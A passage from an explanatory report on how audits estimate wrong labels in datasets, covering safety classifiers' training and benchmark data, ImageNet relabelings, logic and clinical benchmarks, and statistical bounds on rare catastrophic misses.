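The savings are also uncertain, because ATLAS benefits from directing checks only when some strata are much more uncertain than others. This is plausible for harmfulness labels, which auditors can group by recorded label, source or classifier score. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when language models' judgments helped decide which items people labeled. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, its method needed about 870 human labels to reach a margin of 5 percentage points, compared with about 1,100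 for the best competing method.

A margin of 2 percentage points would be useful for the harmful labels in the invented dataset, 10% of which are wrong, but too wide for the safe labels, of which 0.31% are wrong. Even in CleanCoNLL, the 281 checks gave a margin larger than the 1.2% error rate.

Directed checks can make blind relabeling harder. Peters and colleagues recommend choosing the items first and then shuffling them, so that raters can't tell which are most suspicious. ATLAS selects each item only after the previous result is in, so auditors can't shuffle the whole sample in advance and have to rely on the other precautions, such as mixing in ordinary items.

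## What audits of safety datasets have found

In published audits of safety datasets, the estimated share of wrong labels ranges from 0.5% to about 20%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the auditors chose the items and who judged them. The broadest audit relied mainly on software, and its best-known figure is the share of labels the software changed, not the share that were wrong.

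### Comparing each label with its neighbors

Zhu and colleagues examined 11 sets of safety labels with Docta, a free tool they wrote to reduce the cost of checking labels by hand. One of their sources was Civil Comments, which contains about two million online comments with seven labels each. Its publisher, Jigsaw, paid 1.5 cents per judgment, so ten judgments for every label cost roughly $2 million.

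Docta uses a ready-made language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts end up close together. It then finds each text's two nearest neighbors and assumes that all three texts have the same true label. If they do, their recorded labels work like three raters' labels for a single item, and any disagreement must come from labeling errors. Docta doesn't train a classifier on the dataset.

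With two possible labels, the method amounts to solving three equations for the prevalence π, the false-alarm rate a and the miss rate b:

Share of items labeled harmful = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a

Share of neighboring pairs both labeled harmful = π(1 − b)² + (1 − π)a²

Share of triples all labeled harmful = π(1 − b)³ + (1 − π)a³

Docta calculates the shares on the left and searches for the values of π, a and b that best fit them. The error rates a and b make up its error table.

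As with three raters, the equations can fit the counts perfectly even if the assumption behind them is false. Suppose half the items in a dataset are harmful and every label is correct, but one triple in five contains both harmful and safe items. If half of these mixed triples have two harmful items and half have two safe ones, the equations give an error rate of 7%, because they assume that all three items in a triple have the same true label and so count every mixed triple as evidence of mislabeling.

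Docta chooses which labels to change by scoring how well each item's recorded label matches those of its neighbors. It then ranks the items within each label by score and flags the lowest, up to the number of errors that the error table implies.

Harmfulness can depend on details that barely affect an embedding. In one conversation from SafeRLHF, a user asked how to find the combination to a boss's safe, and the assistant mainly suggested asking the boss. Docta changed the label from safe to unsafe. In another, the assistant blamed vaccine preservatives for autism, then added that no scientific evidence supports a link, and Docta changed the label from unsafe to safe. Zhu and colleagues list both as detected errors, but both changes look doubtful. Conversations with similar embeddings may have shared the topic but deserved a different label.

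### Eleven sets of labels from five datasets

Docta changed 6.16% of the labels on average across the 11 sets. Seven of the sets contain the same comments from Civil Comments with different labels. The other four come from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and two Anthropic datasets.

| Set of labels | Estimated share of safe items labeled harmful (a) | Estimated share of harmful items labeled safe (b) | Labels changed |
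|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 26.5% | 35.7% | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: obscenity | 36.9% | 27.4% | 2.22% |
| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 27.1% | 17.9% | 5.74% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 30.4% | 22.0% | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 32.9% | 18.4% | 3.95% |
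| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |

Without the two Anthropic sets, the average falls to 4.5%. Many of the errors in those sets arose when Zhu and colleagues converted the data. For the Harmless dataset, people had compared pairs of conversations and chosen the less harmful one in each. The researchers split each pair, labeling the chosen conversation harmless and the other harmful. If both conversations were dangerous, or both were fine, one of the new labels had to be wrong. According to the resulting error table, the labels are no better than coin flips, which the researchers attribute mainly to splitting the pairs. When they kept the pairs together, Docta flagged 5.4% of them as possibly having the wrong choice.

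Even some of those choices have no clear answer. In one flagged pair, a user asked whom to steal money from. One reply said stealing isn't a good idea, and the other said nobody may take money without permission. Neither reply helps the user steal, so it is hard to say which is more harmful.

The Red-Team dataset's original labels rated the harmfulness of whole conversations on a five-level scale. Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. In one exchange labeled harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. Docta changed the label to harmless, which seems right, but the exchange had probably inherited its original label from a longer conversation.

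The Civil Comments labels also depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. Each comment came with the share of raters who had seen it as toxic, threatening and so on. The researchers labeled a comment toxic if that share reached 30%, but used a cutoff of 10% for most other categories. A comment can therefore be labeled a threat even if nine in ten raters saw no threat.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) later audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which includes the preference pairs that Docta's developers had split. The researchers examined its contents by hand and with automated tools, tested how it affects model safety, and reviewed the 100 most influential papers that cite it. They found quality problems and flaws in how the dataset's task was conceived, and report that these can make models behave less safely toward some demographic groups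 than others. Correcting individual labels would fix only part of this, because a label can be correct under the labeling instructions and still reflect a poor idea of harmlessness.

### An error table that does not fit the data

The error tables imply many more wrong labels than Docta changed. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates for truly safe and truly harmful items, weighted by the number of each. For Civil Comments toxicity, it must therefore lie between 23% and 30%, but Docta changed only 4.8% of the labels.

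The toxicity table also conflicts with the number of toxic labels. Of the truly safe comments, 29.7% would have a toxic label, as would 77.3% of the truly toxic ones. Whatever the prevalence, at least 29.7% of all comments would then be labeled toxic. But Zhu and colleagues report that only 14% are, and they put the ratio of harmless to harmful labels in Civil Comments at about ten to one. Putting the 14% into the first of the three equations gives

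π = (0.14 − 0.297)/(0.773 − 0.297) = −33%

As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, a negative prevalence is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for these items. The other six Civil Comments tables have the same problem, since each implies that at least 26% of comments are labeled harmful.

The contradiction would disappear if the table came from a sample with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic labels, though neither the paper nor its appendix describes such a sample. About 34% of the toxic labels and 19% of the non-toxic ones would then be wrong. Weighting these rates by the real share of each label gives an overall error rate of about 21%, still more than four times the share that Docta changed.

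Zhu and colleagues also summarize each error table in a single score, which they call data credibility. With two labels, it equals

1 − √[(a² + b²)/2]

The score is 1 if every label is correct and 0.5 if the labels were assigned by coin flip. For toxicity, it rose from 0.74 to 0.80 after Docta changed the labels. The increase is weak evidence that the changes were right, because both the score and the changes depend on agreement between neighbors. Changing a correct label to match its neighbors would also tend to raise the score. Even after the changes, the toxicity table implied that between 14% and 24% of the labels were wrong.

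### What people found when they checked

To test Docta, Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators recheck the toxicity labels of 1,000 random comments that Docta had flagged and 1,000 random comments that it hadn't. The paper doesn't say whether the annotators saw the recorded labels.

| | Share of dataset | Comments checked | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by Docta** | 4.8% | 1,000 | 415 |
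| **Not flagged** | 95.2% | 1,000 | 189 |

The annotators found 604 errors, and the researchers report that Docta had detected 68.7% of them (415 of 604). That figure describes the sample, half of which consisted of flagged comments. Weighting each group by its real size gives a very different result:

0.048 × 41.5% + 0.952 × 18.9% = 20.0%

The annotators' verdicts imply that about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong, with a sampling margin of about 2.3 percentage points. The errors Docta flagged make up 2.0% of the dataset, or about a tenth of all the errors.

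The annotators also rejected most of Docta's changes. Among the 1,000 flagged comments, Docta had changed 903 labels from non-toxic to toxic, and the annotators agreed with 342 of those changes. They agreed with 73 of the 97 changes from toxic to non-toxic.

| Labels for the 1,000 flagged comments | Missed harms | False alarms | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded labels** | 342 | 73 | 415 |
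| **Docta's labels** | 24 | 561 | 585 |

Applying every change would therefore have raised the dataset's error rate from 20.0% to 20.8%. It would have removed 318 missed harms but added 488 false alarms, so the changes would still be worthwhile if a missed harm is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm (λ above 1.5).

This helps explain why the changes improved classifiers on some tests. The researchers trained one version of BERT, a small language model, on the recorded labels and another on Docta's labels, then scored both against the annotators' verdicts. The F1 score was 47.3 out of 100 with the recorded labels and 53.9 with Docta's. F1 doesn't count safe items correctly labeled safe, so it can be higher for a set of labels that catches more harm even if more of its labels are wrong. On the 1,000 flagged comments, the recorded labels would score an F1 of about 10, compared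 with 54 for Docta's.

A second check produced a much lower error rate. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 random items from each of three datasets and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge them. A human annotator then read the items and the models' explanations and gave a verdict, which the researchers treated as true. By that standard, 9.0% of the Civil Comments toxicity labels, 10.7% of the BeaverTails labels and 8.5% of the SafeRLHF labels were wrong, each with a margin of about 4 points.

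The two estimates for Civil Comments, 20% and 9%, are too far apart for chance to explain, so the annotators must have applied different standards or worked in ways that affected their verdicts. The two checks also gave different results for Docta's changes. In the second check, the changes raised the accuracy of the toxicity labels from 91.0% to 95.3%. Since Docta changed only 4.8% of the labels in the whole dataset, about 94% of the changes would have to be right for a gain that large, compared with 41.5% in the first check. The published percentages also aren't all multiples of 0.5%, as simple shares of 200 would be, so the researchers may have left some items out.

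The second check was not blind, and the first, though much larger, may not have been either. But both found more wrong labels than Docta had changed, so the share of labels changed probably underestimates the error rate, at least for these three datasets.

The researchers also estimate that Docta would save about 90% of the human work needed to find toxic comments labeled non-toxic. They assume that such comments make up 3% of the dataset, so one in 29 comments labeled non-toxic would be toxic. If all 189 errors among the unflagged comments were toxic comments labeled non-toxic, that share would be nearly one in four. Checking at random would then find them far more often, and Docta would save about 40% of the work.

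### When developers judge their own model's failures

A developer can also find wrong labels in a benchmark by reviewing the items its model appears to get wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes two small classifiers that decide whether a prompt is harmful. The team tested them on seven public benchmarks, including ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, then reviewed 1,420 failures from two rounds of testing in English. They classified each failure as a model error, a benchmark labeling error, or unclear.

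The team judged 731 of the failures (51.5%) to be benchmark mislabels, 648 (45.6%) to be genuine model errors and 41 (2.9%) to be unclear. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses, where the model had passed a prompt labeled harmful, but in only 3% of the over-flags, where it had blocked a prompt labeled safe. These percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 over-flags.

The reviewers judged items against HaloGuard's own "constitution", a written policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. The team had also used this policy to generate the model's training data, so the model and the reviewers were likely to interpret harm in the same way. The account of the review doesn't identify the reviewers or mention any blinding. The review covered only items where the model and the benchmark disagreed, so a reviewer who knew the benchmark's label also knew the model's answer.

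Many of the disputed labels seem to reflect different policies rather than labeling mistakes. The prompts that the team considers wrongly labeled harmful include requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men and a plan for world domination. Under HaloGuard's policy, harmfulness depends on whether the user wants help with something dangerous or illegal. An insult aimed at the chatbot scores near zero because it doesn't request anything. A benchmark that also covers hateful or offensive language could reasonably label some of these prompts harmful.

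*HaloGuard 1.0* offers a different explanation, that cautious annotators label borderline prompts harmful. Its reviewers ruled that the prompt was safe in at least 80% of the 1,420 cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, regardless of which had called it harmful. The team didn't automatically excuse its model, since it accepted that the model was wrong in nearly all the cases where only the model had called the prompt harmful. But the same pattern would appear if the team's policy simply counted fewer kinds of prompts as harmful than the benchmarks' policies do.

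The few exceptions matter more for safety. About 15 of the apparent over-flags were harms the benchmarks had missed, including roleplay involving characters who might be minors and usable attack instructions inside a fictional story.

The 51.5% comes only from the model failures the team reviewed. Wrong labels are more common among failures than among the items a model gets right, so the figure can't be used as the error rate of any dataset. Some prompts may also have failed in both rounds and been counted twice. Combining the figures with the smaller model's error rates gives a rough estimate for the benchmarks. That model missed 9.5% of the prompts labeled harmful. If the benchmark was wrong in 77% of those cases, at least 7% of its harmful labels conflict with HaloGuard's policy. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for prompts labeled safe. Both are minimums, because the model may also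 have agreed with some wrong labels.

Reviewing only failures also makes a model's corrected scores look too good. After the team corrected the labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. The team calls the corrected scores conservative because it did not review every failure, but it also reviewed none of the prompts on which the model and the benchmark agreed.

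Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labeled harmful and 1,000 labeled safe, and the model makes errors at the original rates. Correcting the disputed labels would lower its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.9%. If reviewers also checked the 905 harmful labels that the model agreed with and found 5% of them wrong, the rate would rise to 7.8%.

### Two audits that found almost no errors

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked every label in *ATBench*, their dataset of 1,000 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. The main label indicates whether the agent did anything unsafe. Five reviewers from the research team did the checking. Two independently examined each record and its labels, and a third settled disagreements.

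The auditors changed the main label on five records, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The original labels were split evenly between unsafe and safe, so the error rate was 0.8% for unsafe labels, 0.2% for safe labels, and 0.5% overall.

The rate is low partly because of how the team made the data. A language model wrote the records from a plan that specified whether the agent would behave safely. Before the human audit, another check by a language model looked for records whose labels didn't match the agent's behavior. The 0.5% is therefore the error rate among records that had already passed a filter, and it is little evidence of how accurately people label real conversations.

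The reviewers also saw the labels they were checking, and other results from ATBench suggest that this could matter. Each unsafe record also has three detailed labels, which describe where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The audit changed 165 of these labels, on 26% of the unsafe records. In a separate study, three graduate students independently labeled 50 of the unsafe records, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the corrected labels.

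| Detailed label | Changed in the audit | Students' answers that differed from the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| **How the agent failed** | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| **Resulting harm** | 6.8% | 15.3% |

The students disagreed with a third of the labels for how the agent failed, even after the audit had corrected them. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to categories with similar meanings. Another possible reason is that the reviewers accepted any existing label that seemed plausible, while the students had to choose one themselves. The students didn't relabel records as safe or unsafe, so the study can't show whether a blind audit would have changed more than five of the safe/unsafe labels.

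Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) checked a much smaller part of their dataset, GuardSet, in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. GuardSet combines more than 208,000 prompts from over 55 public datasets, with the original labels converted to "harmful" or "harmless". A PhD student and an undergraduate each reviewed the same 128 items. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127.

If the 128 items were a random sample and all the labels were correct, the formula for a perfect score on gold items would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at

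1 − 0.05^(1/128) = 2.3%

GuardSet could contain up to about 4,800 wrong labels. If the one disputed label was wrong, that limit rises to 3.7%, or about 7,700 labels. Having two reviewers doesn't lower these limits, because both read the same items.

The upper limit on the error rate is higher for safe labels alone. Harmless prompts make up about 48% of GuardSet's training data, so a random sample of 128 would contain about 62 of them. Finding no errors among 62 labels rules out only error rates above 4.7%. Huang and colleagues don't say how they chose the 128 items or whether the reviewers saw the labels first.

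The harmless prompts were also mostly easy to judge, since many were school mathematics, trivia and programming problems. An audit of GuardSet's borderline prompts could find a much higher error rate, just as Redwood's labelers disagreed far more often on adversarial excerpts than on ordinary ones.

### The audits side by side

Of these, only Docta's second check and the full audit of ATBench directly measured the error rate of a whole dataset, and neither was fully blind. Docta's first check can provide that rate only after weighting.

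| Dataset | How items were chosen | Who judged | Blind? | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sets of labels examined with Docta | All items | Software | Not applicable | 6.16%: average share of labels changed |
| Civil Comments toxicity | 1,000 random flagged comments and 1,000 random unflagged ones | In-house annotators | Not stated | 20%: overall error rate, after weighting |
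| Civil Comments toxicity, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF | 200 random items from each | A person who had read ChatGPT's explanations | No, the person saw the models' reasoning | 8.5% to 10.7%: overall error rates |
| Benchmarks in *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,420 failures of the developer's own models | The developer's team | No blinding described | 51.5%: share of reviewed failures blamed on the benchmark |
| ATBench | All 1,000 records | Five members of the research team, two per record | No, the reviewers saw the labels | 0.5%: overall error rate, after filtering |
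| GuardSet | 128 items, method not stated | Two students | Not stated | 0% to 0.8%: overall error rate, if the items were random |

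## What relabeling of other widely used datasets has found

Labeling questions outside safety often have clearer right answers, such as whether a photo shows a school bus or whether a formula matches a sentence. Audit results still depend heavily on the method. For one set of 50,000 photos, the estimated share of wrong labels can range from 6% to 20%, depending on whose judgments the auditors count and how they combine them.

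### Two relabelings of the same 50,000 photos

ImageNet's validation set is a collection of photos that researchers use to test image classifiers. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each of 1,000 categories, then asked people whether each picture showed its category. A wrong label can look plausible to someone who isn't shown any alternatives. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car".

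ReaL, a relabeling of ImageNet's validation photos, used six image models to propose candidate labels. If every model agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it, so nobody rechecked 25,111 of the photos. For the rest, five crowd workers judged up to eight candidates at a time, and the researchers combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene method. This left 3,163 photos with no label.

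*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a later relabeling, ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 photos and drew boxes around the objects a viewer would notice immediately. They could see models' suggestions, which may have influenced them. Before labeling, they studied the photos in each category and wrote a working definition. They preferred renaming a category to discarding its photos. For example, one category nominally covers spikes of grain, but most of its photos show corn. Auditors who kept to the nominal definition might have counted many of those labels as wrong.

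*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two relabelings on the 48,912 photos for which ReImageNet has a firm verdict. A label counts as correct if its category is among those the relabelers found, even if the photo also shows other objects.

| | ReaL: label right | ReaL: label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ReImageNet: label right** | 39,054 | 4,448 | 43,502 |
| **ReImageNet: label wrong** | 2,402 | 3,008 | 5,410 |
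| **Total** | 41,456 | 7,456 | 48,912 |

Under ReImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% under ReaL for all 50,000 photos. The relabelings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of photos, but two teams that rejected labels at random at these rates would agree on 77%, because most labels are right. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong under at least one relabeling, only 31% are wrong under both.

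Guo attributes ReaL's higher rate mainly to the 6% of photos for which its workers accepted no candidate. Auditors can count these photos as errors or leave them out, and this choice changes the rate more than switching from one relabeling to the other does:

| What counts as a wrong label | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong under both relabelings | 6.1% |
| Wrong under ReImageNet, leaving out photos with no ImageNet object | 8.6% |
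| Wrong under ReaL, leaving out photos with no accepted label | 10.0% |
| Wrong under ReImageNet, leaving out photos with unsure verdicts | 11.1% |
| Wrong under ReImageNet, all photos | 12.1% |
| Wrong under ReaL, all photos | 15.7% |
| Wrong under at least one relabeling | 20.2% |

Sampling error can't explain this range, because both relabelings cover the whole set. So a single error rate is hard to interpret unless the auditors also publish their reference and their counting rules. For example, the experts in the 2021 ten-dataset study counted a label as wrong when another also applied. That rule matters for ReImageNet, where a third of the photos have more than one label.

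Neither relabeling is a perfect reference. In an earlier study by the ReImageNet team, trained annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with them on a set of difficult photos. Volkov and colleagues are therefore having annotators review the photos again.

### Why model failures contain so many wrong labels

Some developers build hard tests by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Guo, a researcher at Meta, calls this a failure screen and used the relabelings to measure how many wrong labels remain among the items it keeps. The table uses ReImageNet's verdicts, and its last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

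| Photos kept | Number | Share with a wrong label | Share of all mislabeled photos kept | Share of all correctly labeled photos kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photos | 48,912 | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One classifier (ResNet-50) got them wrong | 11,518 | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| All 66 classifiers got them wrong | 1,833 | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

The increase happens in two steps. First, a classifier that recognizes the object correctly still fails the test if the label is wrong, so mislabeled photos tend to survive the screen even when they are easy. Second, each added classifier gives a correctly labeled photo another chance to drop out, while a mislabeled photo drops out only if a classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label. If π is the error rate of the whole set, c the share of mislabeled photos that survive and f the share of all photos that survive, then

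Error rate among survivors = πc/f = 0.111 × 0.207/0.0375 = 61%

Only 11% of the photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong are correctly labeled photos of a single object, which is what a difficult test should contain.

An audit confined to model failures therefore overstates the error rate of the whole set, here by a factor of 2.5 for one classifier and 5.5 for all 66. The HaloGuard team's 51.5% comes from such an audit. This kind of audit also misses many errors, since 79% of the mislabeled photos here are not among the 1,833.

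As classifiers improve, wrong labels tend to account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The share was 18% for AlexNet, an early classifier, and 42% for the most accurate one. Even in CIFAR-10, where only 0.8% of test labels are wrong, about half of the photos that passed the strictest screens were mislabeled, though some of those screens kept as few as 13 photos.

A test built from images that a model got wrong inherits these errors. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Guo found that for 32% of the ImageNet photos with a firm verdict, none of the answers the test accepts was correct. About half of the best model's errors were on these photos. Adding the correct categories to the accepted answers raised its score from 62.5% to 70.5%. But the model had earned some of its original points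 by giving the same wrong answer as the label. On photos that had a correct category, its score barely changed when only correct categories counted, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

ImageNet-A is a counterexample. It also consists of photos that classifiers got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In Guo's audit, one annotator judged 200 of the labels without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could decide 140 of them, and 10% of those were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, so the audit found no measurable increase in label errors.

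This doesn't rule out enrichment, though. The rate would be 7% if all 60 unclear cases were counted as right and 37% if they were all counted as wrong. ImageNet-A also covers only 200 categories. ImageNet's error rate for those categories is 6.5%, and even the confidence interval allows for a rate more than twice that.

The manual selection may explain why ImageNet-A has so few errors. Guo applied a similar screen, without manual selection, to ImageNet photos from the same 200 categories, and 24% of the photos that remained were mislabeled.

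Volkov and colleagues inferred that ImageNet-A has extra label errors by comparing its labels with the answers of two dissimilar models. Among photos on which the models agreed, their answer contradicted the label for 14.8% in ImageNet-A, compared with 2.6% for ReImageNet's labels in the same categories. They attribute the difference to at least 433 wrong labels among ImageNet-A's 7,500. This assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, but they may be less reliable on ImageNet-A, because its photos were chosen to fool classifiers.

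Developers can still use model errors to find difficult items if they check the labels afterward. ImageNet has 5,735 photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and both relabelings confirm that 444 of these are correctly labeled and show a single object. Models that weren't used to select the photos scored 22% on the full group and 44% on the confirmed photos, so the confirmed photos are still hard.

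### Logic datasets with errors in two-fifths of their items

In logic, a reviewer can check a label against formal rules. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, audited two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. They read FOLIO's 275 validation items and 100 GPT-4-generated items from the MALLS test set, which humans had supposedly already checked.

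| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| **Items read** | 275 | 100 |
| **Wrong formula** | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| **Ambiguous sentence** | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| **Wrong formula, among unambiguous sentences** | 80 of 226 (35%) | 23 of 49 (47%) |

Some formulas had simple faults such as unmatched parentheses, but most were valid and misrepresented the sentence, for instance by leaving out information. Error rates remain high for unambiguous sentences, so ambiguity doesn't explain them.

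Two reviewers trained in logic each read half of the items and then checked the other's half. They initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. They also reviewed 213 formulas from a dataset of logic exercises that instructors had validated with an automatic tool, and found no errors. As with safe gold items, this rules out a false-alarm rate above 1.4% at 95% confidence, at least for exercises of that kind.

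The 42% figure for MALLS is less certain than the 42.5% for FOLIO, because the reviewers took the first 100 test items instead of a random sample. Even a random sample of 100 would have an exact confidence interval of about 32% to 52%.

FOLIO's 42.5% error rate may also not reflect how often individual formulas are wrong. Brunello and colleagues describe each FOLIO item as a whole story with a conclusion. If each item has six formulas and one wrong formula makes the whole item wrong, an error rate of 8.8% per formula would produce 42.5%. Each item also has a label marking its conclusion true, false or unknown, which is closer to a harmfulness label. The reviewers corrected only 17 of these labels. The paper reports this as 8.4% of the dataset, though 17 of 275 is 6.2%.

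Three language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher on FOLIO with the corrected formulas, and 16 to 20 points higher on MALLS. The strongest, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most on both datasets. On FOLIO, its lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the wrong formulas had hidden most of the difference between the two models. But some of the gains may come from better instructions, because the models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use.

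### Two similar error rates for a clinical benchmark

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from case notes. To produce the labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and a script used them to calculate the score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) estimated the error rate among the benchmark's 1,047 test labels in two ways.

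In the audit, the researchers showed the model Gemini 2.5 Pro each label and how the creators had derived it. The model reviewed every label five times, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four reviews rejected it. They found 279 likely errors, or 26.6% of the labels.

In the recomputation, Gemini was given only the note and the question and calculated the score, again five times. The runs agreed closely enough to settle 887 items. The new score differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of them, and another 66 couldn't be answered from the note. These 286 items are 27.3% of the test set and 32% of the 887.

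The two methods gave similar error rates even though they are prone to different mistakes. A reviewer who sees a wrong label may accept it, which lowers the error count, while mistakes in recomputing the score raise it. If either problem were large, the two rates would probably be further apart.

But similar totals don't prove that the methods flagged the same labels. Both methods also used Gemini, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, it could reject the same correct labels in both tests. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that running it five times would not reveal the mistake.

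As a more independent check, physicians judged 50 of the items on which the original and recomputed labels differed most, in most cases calculating the score themselves without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed label on 37 items and the original on 10. If the original label were acceptable for the same 20% of all 286 flagged items, about 229 labels, or 22% of the test set, would be wrong. The true rate could be lower, because the physicians saw the most extreme disagreements, or higher, because they checked none of the other 761 items.

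*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure from a separate audit. Researchers reviewed the test set by hand, had a clinician recheck every item they found questionable, and removed 108 of 1,048 items, or 10%. The clinician would not have seen errors that looked plausible in the first review.

Many of the errors come from the scripts, so they affect whole groups of labels. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20 faults in the benchmark's 55 calculators. One calculator misspelled "liver disease" and so gave patients with the condition no points for it. Such errors are easy to fix once found, but a small random sample may contain few or no items from the affected calculator.

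Krohn-Grimberghe also examined 58 items that both a mid-range model and the stronger GPT-5.2 had failed in a later version of the benchmark, and attributed 19 of the failures to the label or the scoring. The review drew on GPT-5.2's assessment of its own answers. Those 19 items are 33% of the failures examined but 1.7% of the 1,100 test items.

Wrong labels can also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. On the 50 items that physicians had judged, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4% and the other scored 51.9%. The labels differed most on these items, so the difference overstates the effect on ordinary items. On all 887 settled items, scored against the recomputed labels, the difference was 8.7 percentage points.

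## How precisely error on rare catastrophic cases can be estimated

A few hundred random checks of ImageNet, FOLIO or MedCalc-Bench would find dozens of wrong labels. But catastrophic harms can be so rare that thousands of checks find none, and the auditors then have to work out how many the dataset could still contain.

Suppose 20 of the 2,400 responses labeled harmful in the invented dataset are also labeled "catastrophic" because they give usable help with something like a biological weapon. The auditors confirm all 20, then read the other 2,380 and find none that are catastrophic. Any catastrophic responses that the labelers missed must therefore be among the 97,600 labeled safe.

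### The rule of three

If a share p of the safe labels hide catastrophes, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with a perfect score on gold items, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced.

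Suppose the auditors check 3,000 random safe labels. They would expect to find about nine missed harms, but none of them is catastrophic. The upper bound is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%. Applied to the whole pile, with the exact value of 0.0998%, it gives

0.0998% × 97,600 = 97 hidden catastrophes

20/(20 + 97) = 17%

So the labelers may have caught as few as 17% of the catastrophes, or all of them, since the result is also consistent with no hidden cases. Correcting for the finite dataset lowers the limit only from 97 to 95. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the limit rises to about 150. Finding a single catastrophe in the sample would raise the 95% limit to about 154.

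Checking more labels helps slowly. If K catastrophes are hidden and the auditors check a share f of the pile, the chance that they miss all K is about (1 − f)ᴷ. To rule out three hidden cases, they need

(1 − f)³ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

That is about 61,600 responses, or more than 1,000 hours of work at one minute each. The table shows what the auditors can conclude at 95% confidence if they find nothing:

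| Hidden catastrophes ruled out | Safe labels to check | Share of the pile | Lowest share of catastrophes the labelers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 or more | 3,000 | 3% | 17% |
| 20 or more | 13,600 | 14% | 51% |
| 10 or more | 25,300 | 26% | 69% |
| 5 or more | 44,000 | 45% | 83% |
| 3 or more | 61,600 | 63% | 91% |
| Any | 92,700 | 95% | 100% |

These figures assume that the auditors recognize every catastrophe they read. If they recognize only half, the upper bound on hidden cases after 3,000 clean checks rises from 97 to about 195.

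Auditors also can't add up the limits for separate parts of a dataset. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. If the auditors divided the safe pile into ten equal topics and checked 300 labels in each, the limit for each topic would be about 97. The ten limits would add up to about 970, although the 3,000 checks together support a limit of about 97 for the whole pile.

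### Elusion tests in legal document review

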